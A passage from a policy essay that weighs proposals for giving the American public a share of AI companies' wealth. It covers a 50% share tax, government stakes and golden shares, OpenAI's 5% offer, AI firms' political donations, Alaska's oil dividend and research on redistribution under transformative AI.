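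A truly one-time tax would do less harm to future investment than the 50% rate suggests. Existing shareholders, including people who own AI shares through a pension, would lose half of their stake. Later investors would buy at a price that already reflected the public's half, so they would lose nothing unless Congress repeated the tax. But they might well fear a repeat. If they think there is a one-in-five chance of another 50% tax, they expect to lose 10% on average and will pay less for new shares. Like the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the government has trouble making a credible promise about its future policy.

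The sales threshold could also discourage growth. If a start-up worth $10 billion has annual sales of $199 million, another $2 million in sales could cost its owners $5 billion, so they would have good reason to stay small, sell the company or move it abroad. A rate that rose gradually with size would largely avoid this. Moving is harder for an established developer that relies on American data centres and customers, so the bill would probably affect where founders start new AI companies more than where OpenAI is based.

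Concentrated control seems a more serious objection. Four of the seven commissioners could decide how to cast half the votes in every large American AI company. They could block a plan to withhold a useful model from the public, but they could also help a president who wanted AI companies to favour the government. The bipartisan list of nominees offers some protection. The commission would also own half of each competitor, so it might prefer high prices. If 100 million users paid an extra $10 a month, the companies would take in another $12 billion a year, and half of any resulting profit would belong to the fund.

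### When the government is both owner and regulator

A government that owns shares in a developer loses money if it delays that developer's models. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose $6.25 billion, or about $18 per resident. A rule that cut the value of Sanders's fund by 10% would reduce the fund by $700 billion and each person's yearly payment by about $100. Voters might then oppose the rule.

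The government already has an interest in profits because it taxes them at 21%, and a 5% stake in every developer would add only modestly to that. A stake in only one developer creates a different problem, because the government would gain when that company did better than its rivals. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The article adds that the administration acquired its stakes without approval from Congress. It may not be able to do the same with AI developers. Axios notes that the Intel deal relied on an existing law on chip subsidies, and that a deal with the developers would probably need a new one.

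Trump has also considered a stake in Nvidia. He told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, but told CNBC he worried about legal problems such as insider trading. His own portfolio includes tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate the government's holdings.

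The government can also hold a share that gives it control but no income. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A similar share in an AI developer could give the public a say over, for example, who may use the strongest models, without making the government depend on the share price. But the sitting president would probably decide how to use it.

### Why a company would offer 5%

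Altman supported sharing AI wealth well before the government began to control the release of OpenAI's models, which is good evidence that his interest is sincere. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares to a fund for all American adults. If the fund kept its shares, it would own more than a fifth of each company after ten years. The 2026 offer of a single 5% transfer is much smaller, equal to about two years of that tax.

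The timing of the offer is consistent with OpenAI wanting gentler regulation. Axios reported that the White House was still deciding when the company could release its strongest models widely. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. Investors have a reason to dislike the offer, because it would dilute their shares, but they also know these companies well.

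A gift of this size could pay for itself. If OpenAI gives away 5% of its shares, the other owners break even when the deal raises the company's value by about 5.3%. If there were a 20% chance of a rule that would halve OpenAI's value, and a friendlier government cut that chance to 10%, the company's expected value would rise by about 5.6%, leaving the owners slightly ahead.

Public discontent gives companies another motive to make these offers. Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI development was going too fast, and about 80% said it was very or extremely important for the government to prioritise protecting jobs from AI. The article calls the promises of shares a "misdirect" because they address neither concern. That criticism is fair, since a $150 share does not protect a job, but the cited poll results don't measure whether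 people would also like to own part of the companies.

Anthropic's offers are open to similar readings. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Pledges $200 Million to Research AI's Impact* reports that Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. The suggestion is more convincing because such taxes would cost Anthropic and its shareholders money. But Reuters' *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* describes the co-founder's planned gift as part of an effort to improve relations with the administration. Trump Accounts give $1,000 to American children born between 2025 and 2028.

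Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* notes that temporary income support may dampen a political backlash, while investment accounts would let the typical voter benefit from AI as an owner. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite makes temporary payments in order to dampen a backlash. The payments can still be good for those who get them, but this motive is a reason to secure lasting terms while the companies still want public support.

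A deal to share AI wealth can also change a government's motives. A government that receives a few billion dollars a year from AI can manage without the money, but one that has promised every citizen $1,000 a year from AI revenue would find it very hard to slow the industry down. This resembles the resource curse, except that voters would share the money and so might defend the industry too.

### What AI companies pay for in politics

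Political donations are in some ways better evidence of priorities than these offers, because the donors have already given the money. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million in initial commitments. It campaigns for one national set of AI rules in place of differing state laws. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Federal Election Commission filings. These were personal gifts, so they are better evidence of the priorities of one of OpenAI's leaders than of the company's policy.

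Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation fits Anthropic's stated support for regulation, though such rules can also burden smaller rivals. Both groups were created to influence government regulation of AI, not to win the public a share of the profits from AI.

Official records are incomplete. Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits like Public First Action generally don't have to. Companies' lobbying reports list the subjects they raised and their total spending, but not how much they spent on each subject. A company could therefore mention a public wealth fund in one meeting and spend nearly all its lobbying money opposing a safety rule, and its reports would not show how little it spent on the fund.

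Anthropic says none of the shares in its new fund will go toward lobbying or political contributions, but the company can still spend its other money on politics.

### Which kind of share would last

Alaska, which Sanders's office cites as a precedent, has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and the payment fell to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, so residents could lose part of a payment they had received for decades, even though they could vote.

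Accounts in people's own names would be harder to cut, for the same reason that land reform was hard to reverse. A later Congress could stop new deposits, but taking back existing shares would anger millions of account holders. The accounts would also take a long time to make a difference. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years, and Anthropic concedes that accounts would do nothing for people who lose their jobs soon. People who need money could sell their shares early, which would concentrate ownership again.

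Sharing capital also makes economic sense if AI eventually does nearly all work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys proposals ranging from basic income to taxes on robots, computing power, land and tokens. In its framework, production needs physical equipment and people or AI to direct it. Once AI can do all the directing and becomes abundant, equipment such as chips and robots is the scarce input, and its owners' share of income approaches 100%.

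Growiec and colleagues conclude that a lasting fall in inequality requires people to share ownership of this equipment or the income from it. The state could give everyone capital, or tax capital to pay a basic income that rises with capital income. The link to capital income matters because a fixed payment shrinks relative to growing incomes. For example, $1,000 is 2% of an average income of $50,000 but only 0.2% if incomes grow tenfold.

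Share ownership is very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Their conclusions apply to a world where AI does all essential work and remains aligned with human interests. They deliberately leave out details such as monopoly power, so their framework is more useful for deciding what the public should own than for estimating how much money any policy would raise.

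A stake in OpenAI may be the wrong asset to give the public, because competition could push down model developers' profits while the owners of chips, data centres and robots grow rich. A fund that invested in all of these businesses, including developers, would be safer than one that held only developers, and much safer than shares in a single company.

Under the same framework, profits that go to foreign owners count as a loss to the people of the country where the AI is used. The American proposals would reduce this loss only for Americans. A Kenyan accountant who lost her job to an American model would get nothing from Sanders's fund or a 5% stake in OpenAI, and the Kenyan government would have no shares to distribute.
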